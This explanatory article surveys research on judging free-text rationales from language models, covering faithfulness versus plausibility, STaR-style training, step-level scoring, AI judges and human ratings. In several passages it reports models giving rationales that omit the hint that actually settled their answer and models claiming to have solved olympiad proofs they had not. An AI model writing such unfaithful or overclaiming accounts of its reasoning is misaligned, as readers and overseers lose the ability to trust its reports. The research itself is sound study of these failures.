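# Evaluating the quality of free-text rationales from language models

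## What is a free-text rationale, and what could make one good?

A free-text rationale is an explanation of an answer in ordinary language. For example, a model asked whether a pear would sink in water may answer "no" and add that a raw pear is less dense than water. Researchers usually call the answer the label, because many of their tests offer the model a fixed set of options. The gold label is the correct option, and the predicted label is the one the model picked. A model's rationale for its own answer is called a self-explanation, but people and other models can also write rationales for that answer.

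The quality of a rationale is separate from the accuracy of the answer. A model can pick the right answer and justify it with a false claim, or defend a wrong answer in clear and sensible prose. Researchers have therefore tried to measure whether a rationale contains valid reasoning, adds anything to the question and answer, helps the reader, and reflects what led the model to its answer. A rationale can do well on some of these criteria and badly on others.

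### Free text and highlighted words

The main alternative to free text is the highlight, a set of words picked out of the input as the grounds for an answer. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of explanations and finds both kinds, along with structured explanations, which must follow a set form such as a chain of facts. One of its examples comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. In the first sentence a dog runs on a track, and in the second the dog runs around his yard. A highlight can mark "track" and "yard", but the reader has to work out why they conflict. The free-text explanation gives the reason: "A race track is not usually in someone's yard."

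Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, argued that highlights necessarily fall short on questions that require background knowledge. One of their examples asks what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do, and the right option is "have fun". Choosing it depends on knowing that eating a hamburger with friends usually means a good time. No words in the question express this, so there is nothing suitable to highlight.

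This freedom of wording makes free text harder to test. A researcher can check a highlight by deleting the highlighted words and seeing whether the model's answer changes. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that this check is not possible for free-text rationales because they are not part of the input.

### Rationale first or answer first

A language model writes from left to right, and each word depends on the words before it. The order of rationale and answer therefore decides which of them can influence the other. In Sun's notation, slightly simplified, the two orders are:

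Answer first: ŷ ∼ p(y | x), then r ∼ p(r | x, ŷ)

Rationale first: r ∼ p(r | x), then ŷ ∼ p(y | x, r)

Here x is the question, r the rationale and ŷ the predicted label. The sign ∼ means the model samples its output from the distribution on the right.

When the answer comes first, the rationale cannot have helped to produce it. The rationale may still describe accurately how the model reached the answer, but nothing in the procedure guarantees this. Narang and colleagues, who trained a model of this type in 2020, warned in a passage quoted by Wiegreffe and colleagues that it could simply make up a reasonable-sounding explanation. Researchers can also supply the answer themselves. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) required the model to explain the answer a hint had pointed to, including on questions where the model had given a different answer despite the hint. A fluent model can justify an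 answer it never chose as readily as one it did, and the two rationales may look alike.

A rationale written before the answer is a chain of thought. The model can use it to reach the answer, but doesn't necessarily do so. It may have settled on an option from the start and written steps that lead to it. Critics of the rationale-first order argued early on that a model can hardly explain a label before it has predicted one, at least implicitly.

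Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this with versions of the 220-million-parameter T5 language model. They compared a joint model, which gave an answer and a rationale together, with a pipeline, in which one model wrote a rationale from the question and a second model chose an answer from the rationale alone. To measure how clearly each kind of rationale indicated the correct answer, they had another model guess the answer without seeing the question. On one set of commonsense questions, this model was right 84.8% of the time with human rationales, 62.0% with the joint model's and 53.5% with the pipeline's. Adding the question back raised the result for human rationales to 90.4%. The increase makes sense, because a rationale like the remark about hamburgers and good times is meant to be read alongside the question.

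The pipeline's rationale writer never saw a label in training, so the comparison partly reflects a difference in training data, which weakens the experiment as evidence about order. Models that now write a chain of thought also see both the question and their own rationale when they answer, so they don't have the old pipeline's handicap. Their rationales may still justify conclusions they had already settled on, and later tests address this concern directly.

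### From crowdworkers to prompts

The field began with explanations written by people. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) added them to an existing collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs for natural language inference. They hoped to train models that justify their decisions and to improve how models represent sentences. According to *NILE* (2020), a later system trained on this data, the crowdworkers first highlighted words that could explain the label, then used those words to write an explanation. In 2019 Rajani and colleagues released CoS-E, which contains similar explanations for multiple-choice commonsense questions. Its later version has 10,962 examples. In 2021 Aggarwal and colleagues released ECQA, which covers the same kind of question, has the same number of examples and is of higher quality.

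These collections had faults that matter when they are used as a standard. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that the misspelled sentence "rivers flow trough valleys" is the explanation for 529 different CoS-E examples, probably because of a single worker. The e-SNLI dataset excludes explanations that match any of 56 uninformative templates, but the remaining explanations still largely follow 28 templates tied to particular labels, such as "X is another form of Y". Wiegreffe and Marasović do not count every template as a defect, since some tasks naturally produce explanations of the same shape.

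Even a careful human explanation is only one of many acceptable ones, so a model can give a good reason that shares few words with the human-written reference. This is why Wiegreffe and colleagues chose not to measure quality with BLEU, a common metric based on word overlap.

From 2022, researchers found that large models would explain their answers after seeing only a few worked examples in the prompt. This reduced the need for human-written explanations, and researchers began training other models on the rationales that models wrote. In *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023) collected rationales from GPT-3 to train a model about 200 times smaller, and kept those that came with a correct answer. This filter checks only the answer, so it also keeps bad rationales that accompany correct answers.

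### What a rationale is for

A rationale can improve the model's answer, help a reader, or explain the model's behavior. Each purpose has its own standard of quality, and much confusion in the literature comes from applying one purpose's standard to another.

If a rationale is meant to improve the model's answers, the test is whether the model gets more questions right when it writes one first. Sun notes that chain of thought arose mainly for this purpose. The test doesn't assess what the text contains, so a muddled rationale that raises accuracy does better than a lucid one that leaves it unchanged.

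If a rationale is meant to help a reader, the standard is human utility, which Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) define in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* as the advantage a rationale gives ordinary people in solving tasks they could not otherwise solve. They have a person answer a question, read the rationale and then answer again. A rationale is "useful" if the person goes from wrong to right, and "not useful" if the person is wrong after reading it. If the person was right both times, it is "unsure", because the rationale may have contributed nothing. One useful rationale listed the presidents Alan Greenspan had lived through, so that a reader could count whether there were at least a baker's dozen. The scheme is simple to apply but coarse, because "not useful" covers both a rationale that fails to correct a mistake and the much worse case of one that leads a person to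 abandon the right answer.

If a rationale is meant to explain how the model reached its answer, the standard is faithfulness, which is how accurately the rationale reflects the reasoning process that produced the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separated this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and most later work has kept the distinction. The paper illustrates the danger of confusing the two with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge would have good reason to rely on it.

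Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot rate an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Showing that users perform better with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Suppose a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users will soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and so loses something. Sun, writing six years later, still describes the available tests as proxies, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly.

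Plausibility fits none of these purposes very well. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as how convincing an explanation is, whether or not the model was correct, and calls pursuing it in AI explanations an ethical issue. That seems right but incomplete. A persuasive rationale for a wrong answer does more damage than an unconvincing one, but a reader can hardly use an explanation that makes no sense, so human utility requires some plausibility.

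Authors use these words differently. Ramnath and colleagues call a rationale plausible if it makes logical, factual or common sense, which is closer to truth than to persuasion. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, count a rationale as faithful if either the model's computation or the evidence provided supports it. Only support from the model's computation fits Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness.

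### Could Chuck Norris ride a horse?

An example shows how a rationale can meet some of these standards and fail others. StrategyQA, a dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, consists of yes/no questions whose reasoning steps the reader must work out. A question in that style is "Could Chuck Norris ride a horse?", about the American actor and martial artist. Here are four invented rationales for the right answer, "yes".

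| Rationale for "yes" | Fault | Standard it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Riding horses can carry an adult of ordinary weight, and Norris rode on screen in *Walker, Texas Ranger*. | None in the text | None that a reader can check |
| Chuck Norris is a person who could ride a horse. | Restates the answer | New information |
| Norris won an Olympic medal in show jumping, so he could ride a horse. | The medal is fictitious | Valid reasoning |
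| Norris trained in martial arts for decades, which builds balance and strength, and riding takes both. | Omits the hint that settled the answer | Faithfulness |

All four accompany the correct answer, so a score based on accuracy cannot tell them apart.

The restatement is a vacuous rationale, one that only joins the question and the answer into a statement. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) notes that models often produce these. The restatement might still change the mind of a reader who had guessed "no", but only by giving the answer away, a problem known as label leakage.

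The rationale about the Olympic medal could also move a reader from "no" to "yes", and the before-and-after method would then count it as useful. Joshi and colleagues give a real example, a "useful" rationale about whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. It dates the start of that movement to the late 1600s, more than two centuries too early, yet it led readers to the correct "yes". A measure of human utility therefore needs a separate check on whether the rationale is true.

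Suppose the user's message that prompted the martial arts rationale included a remark like one in the test questions of *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), in which the user remembers learning the answer at school. Suppose also that the same model answers "no" when a researcher removes the remark. Then the remark determined the answer, but the rationale doesn't mention it. A reader who sees only the rationale can't detect the omission, because every statement in it is true and the argument is reasonable. Detecting it requires running the model again on a changed input.

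For the same reason, we can't assume that the rationale about *Walker, Texas Ranger* is faithful. It reads the best of the four, but the model may have reached "yes" in some other way.

### Tools for measuring and training

A simulator is a person or model that tries to predict an answer, once from the question alone and once with the rationale added. The rationale's simulatability is the simulator's accuracy with the rationale minus its accuracy without it. The simulator usually predicts the answer of the model being explained, but some researchers use the gold label instead, which makes the test more about the correct solution and less about that model's behaviour.

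An AI judge is a language model instructed to score or compare texts. For example, Li and colleagues had three models score rationales on twelve attributes, including grammar, completeness and correctness. These judges cost little to run and can handle any style of writing, but they introduce their own errors and biases.

A reward model produces scores that developers use to train another model or to select among its outputs. Developers often build one from human comparisons of pairs of texts, but other scoring models can also serve as reward models. Ramnath and colleagues used Vera, a model that rates a statement's plausibility from 0 to 1.

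Reinforcement learning rewards a model's outputs and trains the model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. An outcome-only reward depends only on the final answer, so the rationale is rewarded according to the answer that follows it. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, the model writes several outputs for the same prompt. Each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely.

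Preference training uses pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one "chosen" and one "rejected". Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on these pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against a frozen copy of the original model. It minimises −log σ(β[d(chosen) − d(rejected)]), where d is the log of the ratio between an output's probability under the new model and its probability under the frozen copy, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly training discourages drift from the original. The pairs can reflect any standard, so if the chosen rationale is the more convincing of the two, the model learns to write convincing rationales.

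## Can the answer be right and the reasoning wrong?

Right answers with bad reasoning cause the most trouble when developers use rationales only to raise accuracy, because they have little reason to check the reasoning.

### Rationales as a means to better answers

The simplest such use is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a few worked examples prompt the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports the effect on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions, GPT-J scored 20.9% when it answered directly, which is about chance, and 36.6% when it wrote a rationale first. On school mathematics problems, rationales made almost no difference (3.0% without them, 3.1% with them).

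STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, turns this kind of prompting into a training method:

1. The model writes a rationale and an answer for every training question, guided by a few worked examples.
2. The researchers discard every rationale whose answer differs from the gold label.
3. For the questions the model got wrong, they add the gold label to the prompt as a hint and ask for a new rationale.
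4. They train a fresh copy of the original model on the rationales that led to correct answers, with the hints deleted, and repeat the process with the new model.

GPT-J reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA this way, compared with 60.0% after training on the answers alone. A version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger scored 73.0%.

Zelikman and colleagues show that the method approximates reinforcement learning with an outcome-only reward. In the notation used earlier, with y as the gold label, the training signal for one question is:

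E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(ŷ, r | x) ]

The term 1(ŷ = y) equals 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The rest of the expression raises the probability of the rationale and the answer together, whatever the rationale contains.

The method assumes that rationales leading to correct answers are better than those leading to wrong ones, which is probably true on average. Crowdworkers who compared rationales for correctly answered questions were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's above the original model's. But many bad rationales can remain even if the average improves.

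Rationale distillation applies similar training to a pair of models. A large "teacher" writes rationales, and a smaller "student" learns to reproduce them along with the labels. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that students trained this way tend to outperform students trained on labels alone. It adds that these methods mostly treat a correct label as sufficient supervision, so a student can learn the teacher's bad arguments along with its good ones.

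### How lucky guesses pass the filter

Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions. On 40 of them it reasons soundly and gets the right answer. On the other 60 its reasoning is unsound and its answers are no better than chance, so it gets about 30 right. A filter that keeps only rationales with correct answers would leave a training set of about 70, of which about 30, or 43%, are unsound. That is lower than the 60% before filtering, but still a large share.

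Lucky guesses are rarer when a question has more options. With five choices, guesses succeed on about 12 of the 60 questions, and the unsound share of correct answers falls to 12 in 52, or 23%. Hardly any guesses succeed on long sums. Zelikman and colleagues saw this contrast in their data. In arithmetic, wrong working nearly always produced a wrong answer. On CommonsenseQA, however, a random guess is right 20% of the time, and simple cues such as similarity of meaning can raise this to about 30% without any reasoning.

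Repeated attempts make the problem worse. Suppose the developers let the model try each yes/no question four times and keep one correct attempt per question. If the model is guessing, the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct is 1 − (1/2)⁴, or about 94%. About 56 of the 60 badly reasoned questions now contribute a rationale, and the share of unsound rationales rises to 56 in 96, or 58%, close to where it started.

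When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied outputs, correct answers with incorrect reasoning became more common, and training on them produced worse models. In arithmetic, the written working eventually became meaningless. They acknowledge that two-choice questions yield many poor rationales and describe filtering these out as an open problem.

A model can also pick the right option from the question itself and then write an irrelevant rationale. One question in the STaR paper asks what a small dog is likely to bark up after a squirrel runs home. The model's rationale reads: "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree." Hints are another source of error. One rationale explained that people wait for flights at airports, then concluded that the answer was the hinted label, "train station". Both rationales would pass the filter. The filter would also discard a sound argument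 that ended with a slip in the last line.

### Scoring the steps

The alternative is to evaluate the reasoning directly. Two early tools, both published in 2023, do this automatically. ROSCOE, by Golovneva and colleagues, is a suite of metrics for step-by-step rationales, including some that test for contradictions between steps. ReCEval, by Prasad and colleagues, scores whether each step is correct and whether it adds information that helps derive the answer. Both rely partly on models trained for natural language inference.

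Li and colleagues found ROSCOE's scores noisy, highly sensitive to style and dependent on a step-by-step format, so they used AI judges instead. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) still uses ROSCOE, alongside PRMBench, which tests whether a model can spot flaws such as redundant or invalid steps and missing conditions.

*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of this research, sorts the field's overlapping terms into four criteria. The table illustrates them with an invented problem: Mia buys three boxes of 12 eggs and breaks five. How many are left?

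| Criterion | What it requires of a step | A step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Agrees with the question and any supplied evidence | "Mia buys four boxes." |
| Validity | Contains no error of inference or calculation | "3 × 12 = 38." |
| Coherence | Uses only premises that have already appeared | "36 − 5 = 31", as the first step |
| Utility | Helps to reach the correct answer | "Eggs contain protein." |

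Utility in this sense is about progress towards the answer. It is separate from human utility, which is about what a reader gains.

Evaluators often check groundedness with a cross-encoder, a model that reads two passages together and scores whether one supports the other. Lee and Hockenmaier report that on REVEAL, a benchmark of commonsense rationales, a cross-encoder judged groundedness accurately but trailed AI judges by more than ten points on validity. A cross-encoder can therefore catch misquoted facts but miss bad inferences. It also needs a text to compare against, and nothing in the question about riding a horse contradicts the false claim that Chuck Norris has an Olympic medal. AI judges can draw on wider knowledge, and *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) instructs its judge to deduct points for invented facts and unsupported assumptions.

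**Validity.** Some metrics require each step to follow from the earlier ones, while others require only that it not contradict them. The remark about squirrels and small dogs would pass the weaker test. A process reward model can also score individual steps, after training on examples that people or other models have marked as right or wrong. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends mechanical checks wherever possible, such as recomputing arithmetic, running a proof checker or replaying an AI agent's actions.

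Researchers often use AI judges where no mechanical check exists, but a correct final answer can mislead these judges. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to distinguish valid from invalid solutions. The probe was about 89% accurate when the reasoning and the answer were both right or both wrong, but less than 50% accurate when the reasoning was invalid and the answer correct. In these mismatched cases, the probe's estimate that the solution was valid started near 0.5 and climbed above 0.8 just before the model gave its verdict. The correct answer seems to have affected the estimate more than the faulty steps did.

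Researchers can easily create incoherent examples by shuffling the steps of a good rationale. Deciding how much a writer may leave out is harder. Lee and Hockenmaier cite the step "A part of something is present in that something", which one group of annotators marked as necessary and another as unnecessary. An expert and a beginner would presumably disagree in the same way.

One way to measure the utility of each step is to compare it with a known solution. Lee and Hockenmaier use the example of the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. With 4, 5, 6 and 7, the reference solution might be 5 + 7 = 12, then 12 − 6 = 6, then 6 × 4 = 24. A model could instead calculate 5 + 7 = 12, 6 − 4 = 2 and 12 × 2 = 24. This solution is equally correct, but a rule that matches steps to the reference would give no credit for the last two.

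Another method samples many continuations from a step and counts how many reach the gold label. An unusual but valid step scores well only if the model can usually reach the right answer from there. On a yes/no question, a worthless step followed by a random guess scores about 0.5. Results that Lee and Hockenmaier collected point to the same weakness. Among process reward models built on the same base model, those trained on continuation counts were much worse at detecting invalid steps than those trained on correctness labels. Combining both kinds of training data worked well.

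Some methods rely on agreement between samples instead of checking the steps. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* builds a new rationale from steps that many sampled rationales share and filters out the rare ones. This removes one-off mistakes, but it could also remove a correct step that appears in only one sample, and it would keep an error that the model makes every time.

In long rationales, current models often try an idea, reject it and start again, so a step-by-step metric can penalise an error that the model has already corrected. Scoring each step separately can also miss an answer that doesn't follow from the steps. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this second problem with a score from 0 to 100 that includes how well the whole rationale supports the answer. The score needs no gold label, but one of its components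 is agreement among repeated answers, and a model that gives the same wrong answer every time would do well on that component.

### How often does it happen?

How often a correct answer comes with invalid reasoning depends heavily on the model and the difficulty of the problem. Lee and Hockenmaier report that 51.8% of the correct-answer solutions to olympiad-level problems in ProcessBench, a 2024 collection of solutions with human-marked errors, contained invalid reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recounts worse results from Mahdavi and colleagues (2025), who tested models on 455 problems from the shortlists of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). When OpenAI's o1 gave the right final answer, its full solution was correct only 12.5% of the time, compared with 0% for DeepSeek R1.

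*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation. Experts graded 11 models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which required full proofs. The models often noticed a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it always held. This can be a good way to find a numerical answer, but it doesn't prove anything. The best model scored 30% and most scored below 5%, yet the models almost always claimed to have solved the problem.

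For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) asked people with olympiad experience to check the reasoning in solutions with correct final answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy, but requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by only 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof. The difference between the models is too large to blame on grading mistakes, since the researchers estimate that each human judge erred about 5% of the time. Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions they analysed, only 114 included a statement that the model could not solve the problem.

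The strongest models have since done much better. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of five models on the 2026 IMO, whose problems appeared after the models' training data ended. A proof earned no points if any essential step lacked a justification. Claude Fable 5 solved every problem. A different leading model audited each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. The other four models did less well, and none solved Problem 3 in 18 runs with the two kinds of agent software tested.

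Some models have also become much better at admitting failure. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, asked models to prove research-level statements that were false. In 168 responses to the August 2026 version, GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof. It identified the statement as false 77 times and said it could not prove it 91 times. Not all models do this yet. Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8% on the October version, below the 66.7% that a model would score by always declining to answer. The test can't detect a bad proof of a true statement.

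Results for small models are much worse. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analysed 10,734 rationales from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of correct answers came with flawed reasoning. The average was highest, at 67.9%, on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different documents. These percentages depend on the study's choice to count any rationale scoring below 0.8 as flawed. Still, the contrast with the leading models fits the finding in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that the gap between correct answers and correct reasoning is smaller in the best and largest models.

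### Correct verdicts without good reasons

An AI judge choosing the better of two answers can also be right by luck. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested seven judges on pairs in which one answer contained a planted error, such as an invented fact or a missing qualification. Whenever a judge chose correctly, another model checked whether the judge's rationale identified the relevant difference or only restated the verdict.

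On a hard subset of 245 pairs, the share of correct verdicts that came with a substantive reason ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for Gemini 2.5 Flash runs from 11% to 78%. The model that checked the reasons agreed with a human annotator on 91.7% of a sample of 120. It erred only by rejecting good reasons, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

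These percentages can make a weak judge look better than it is, because they leave out its wrong verdicts. GPT-4o-mini gave a substantive reason for 75% of its correct verdicts, but it was wrong so often that only about 20% of all its verdicts were both correct and well supported, compared with about 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Training on answers or on rationales

Lee and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on a task where mechanical checks are impossible. The task was to judge whether an image was persuasive for a given message, such as "Make coffee at home". Before training, the models often called an image persuasive just because it showed a relevant object. For example, one model called an image persuasive because it showed a coffee machine, although people had rated the image unpersuasive.

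The researchers trained four small models that accept images and text. In answer-only reinforcement learning, a model received a reward for the correct label. In rationale training, it learned to reproduce rationales written by a larger model that knew the label. The prompts for these rationales varied in whether they asked for opposing evidence and whether they focused on the whole scene or on details.

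Balanced accuracy, which gives the two labels equal weight, averaged 65.8% after answer-only reinforcement learning and 74.5% after rationale training. Ordinary training on labels, without rationales, reached 73.3%, so the rationales added little accuracy. Rationale training did improve the explanations, though. An AI judge found that the image supported 79.3% of the rationales after rationale training, compared with 67.6% after answer-only reinforcement learning and 61.5% with no training. The rationale and the label also agreed about 7 percentage points more often after rationale training than after answer-only reinforcement learning.

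Both methods made the models do worse on another test. The researchers edited each image to weaken the evidence that the rationale cited, then checked whether the model became less confident in its answer. Confidence fell less often in the trained models than in the untrained ones. Training can therefore make rationales describe the image more accurately while citing details that matter less to the model's decision.

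Lee and colleagues suspect that the outcome-only reward strengthened an existing bias towards answering "persuasive". About half the images were persuasive, so giving that answer earned a reward about half the time, regardless of the rationale. When training also adjusted the rationale according to this reward, average accuracy fell to 61.8%. One model then recognised 94.2% of the persuasive images, but only 52.7% of the images it called persuasive were persuasive.

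The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because only rationale training gave the small models access to a larger model's reasoning. On one of the four models, answer-only reinforcement learning produced the better-grounded rationales. The AI judge agreed only moderately with people on groundedness, at 0.418 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Rewards that score the reasoning itself are a separate approach and have their own problems.

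### When every step is valid but nobody can follow

A rationale can also be valid and still explain very little to a person. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

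The computer's check is as strong a guarantee of validity as any rationale is likely to get, but it shows only that the theorem is true, not why. A person reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish the proof, and would still have to work out which lines contained the important ideas. A version with 76,000 lines followed five days after the first, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that computer checks confirmed it too. A person could read that version in under three days at the same pace, but a list of formally correct steps still doesn't pick out the main ideas as an explanation would. *Measuring AI Reasoning* similarly treats validity as evidence of reasoning ability rather than of explanation quality.

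Models that are good at mathematics are not always good at explaining it. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck and colleagues gave each of four AI agents 48 hours and $500 to write a blog post about mathematical research. OpenAI's Sol and Astra models produced technically strong posts that were too long and specialised for a general audience. Only the post by Anthropic's Opus model was both highly relevant and insightful, and it still needed some editing.

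## Can human raters and AI judges recognise a good rationale?

Proof checkers can't verify most rationales, so researchers compare them with human-written explanations, collect human ratings, or use AI judges. These methods evaluate the text of the rationale, often alongside the question and answer, but not how the model reached the answer.

### Similarity to a human explanation

The cheapest method measures how closely a rationale resembles a human-written explanation of the same answer, called the reference. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, counts how many of the rationale's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference. ROUGE, from text summarisation, is similar. BERTScore also counts different words with similar meanings as partial matches. It uses a language model to turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, and measures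 how closely the vectors from the two texts match.

The overlap metrics assume that an explanation is more likely to be good the more words it shares with the reference, as *Explaining Documents' Relevance to Search Queries* (2021) puts it. This assumption can easily fail. Suppose the reference for the question about the pear is "A raw pear is less dense than water."

| Rationale | Words also in the reference | Two-word sequences also in the reference |
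|---|---|---|
| A raw pear is more dense than water. | 7 of 8 | 5 of 7 |
| Water weighs more than the same volume of pear. | 3 of 9 | 0 of 8 |

The first rationale is false and the second is correct, but the first shares far more words with the reference. BERTScore would probably score the first one higher too, because it differs from the reference by only one word.

*e-ViL* (2021) checked several of these metrics against human ratings of 3,566 explanations that models had written for answers about images. The highest Spearman correlation was only 0.293, on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical rankings). On one dataset, where explanations tend to be complex or speculative, BLEU and ROUGE had no significant correlation with human ratings, probably because such answers can be explained in many ways.

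The metrics do better on style than on content. *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) found that BLEU and BERTScore agreed with human ratings of grammar, but much less with ratings of sufficiency and conciseness. In *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), one model added details that had no basis in the image or the question, and its BERTScore did not reflect this.

Researchers still use metrics such as BLEU and BERTScore, which Sun treats as signs of how plausible an explanation would seem to users. On a commonsense dataset, the best BLEU score for one group of models was 10.6 out of 100. A score that low could mean the explanations were poor, or only that the models and the human writers chose different words.

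### What crowdworkers preferred in 2021

Human raters can accept a good explanation however it is worded. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to compare GPT-3's explanations with the human-written ones in CoS-E, ECQA and e-SNLI. They used 250 questions per dataset, and three crowdworkers judged each pair.

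GPT-3 saw 8 to 24 worked examples and the gold label before it wrote each explanation. The researchers supplied the label because, in pilot studies, they had found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer. The comparison therefore doesn't test how well GPT-3 explained its own answers.

The table gives the percentage of judgments that favoured GPT-3, followed by the percentage that favoured the human explanation. The rest were ties.

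| Dataset | Worked examples from the dataset | Worked examples by the researchers | Researchers' examples, then a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8 / 20.3 | 78.9 / 7.2 | 93.5 / 2.9 |
| ECQA | 34.4 / 52.7 | 45.7 / 44.5 | 70.1 / 19.9 |
| e-SNLI | 24.8 / 63.6 | 40.7 / 49.6 | 43.2 / 49.9 |

Better worked examples improved GPT-3's rationales on all three datasets. Their large lead over the CoS-E rationales means little because CoS-E is of poor quality, but after filtering, GPT-3's rationales also beat ECQA's.

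Individual raters often disagreed, however. The researchers measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha ranged from 0.2 to 0.5 in the first two comparisons but was 0.05 for the filtered explanations on ECQA. Raters as a group clearly leaned towards GPT-3, but beyond that overall preference, knowing one rater's choice on a particular pair barely helped predict another's.

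Crowdworkers also rated explanations separately on six qualities and on whether they were acceptable overall. Acceptability had a Spearman correlation of 0.31 with grammar, 0.22 with support for the label and 0.17 with factual accuracy. Its correlation with new information was only 0.05, so explanations that added nothing to the question and answer were accepted almost as often as those that added something.

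Wiegreffe and colleagues collected about 19,000 acceptability judgments for each task and used most of them to train a filter, a model with 3 billion parameters, to choose the best of five GPT-3 explanations. On CommonsenseQA, all three raters accepted the filter's choice 59.9% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the explanation to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability and 30.6% for a random choice.

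Another version of the filter took only the explanation as input, without the question or the answer. It still reached 47.3%, which suggests that raters' approval depends partly on qualities of the writing that have little to do with the question.

The win rates are out of date because this version of GPT-3 came before models trained to follow instructions. Low agreement between raters is still a problem, as the 2026 film recommendation study below shows.

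### Which qualities do people reward?

A preference for one rationale over another doesn't show the reason for it. Li and colleagues tried to identify the reasons by scoring rationales on twelve attributes from earlier research.

| Attribute | What the rationale should do |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Have support in the model's computation or the evidence provided |
| Hallucination | Avoid introducing information that is not in the source |
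| Repetition | Avoid needless repetition |
| Informativeness | Add meaningful, relevant details |
| Plausibility | Sound believable, whether or not it is true |
| Self-consistency | Avoid contradicting itself |
| Source consistency | Avoid contradicting the question |
| Grammar | Be clear and grammatical |
| Arithmetic accuracy | Calculate correctly |
| Conciseness | Be as short as possible without losing information |
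| Completeness | Include all necessary steps and evidence |
| Correctness | Have correct steps and a correct answer |

The rationales came from two collections of human preferences between models' answers: Chatbot Arena, where users compare responses to their own questions, and MT-Bench, a fixed set of test conversations. The researchers kept 1,367 questions on mathematics and logic from Chatbot Arena and 80 reasoning questions from MT-Bench. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored every attribute from 0 to 1, and OLMo 2 32B scored them from 0 to 10. Three of the researchers also scored a random sample, and the analysis used the average of their scores.

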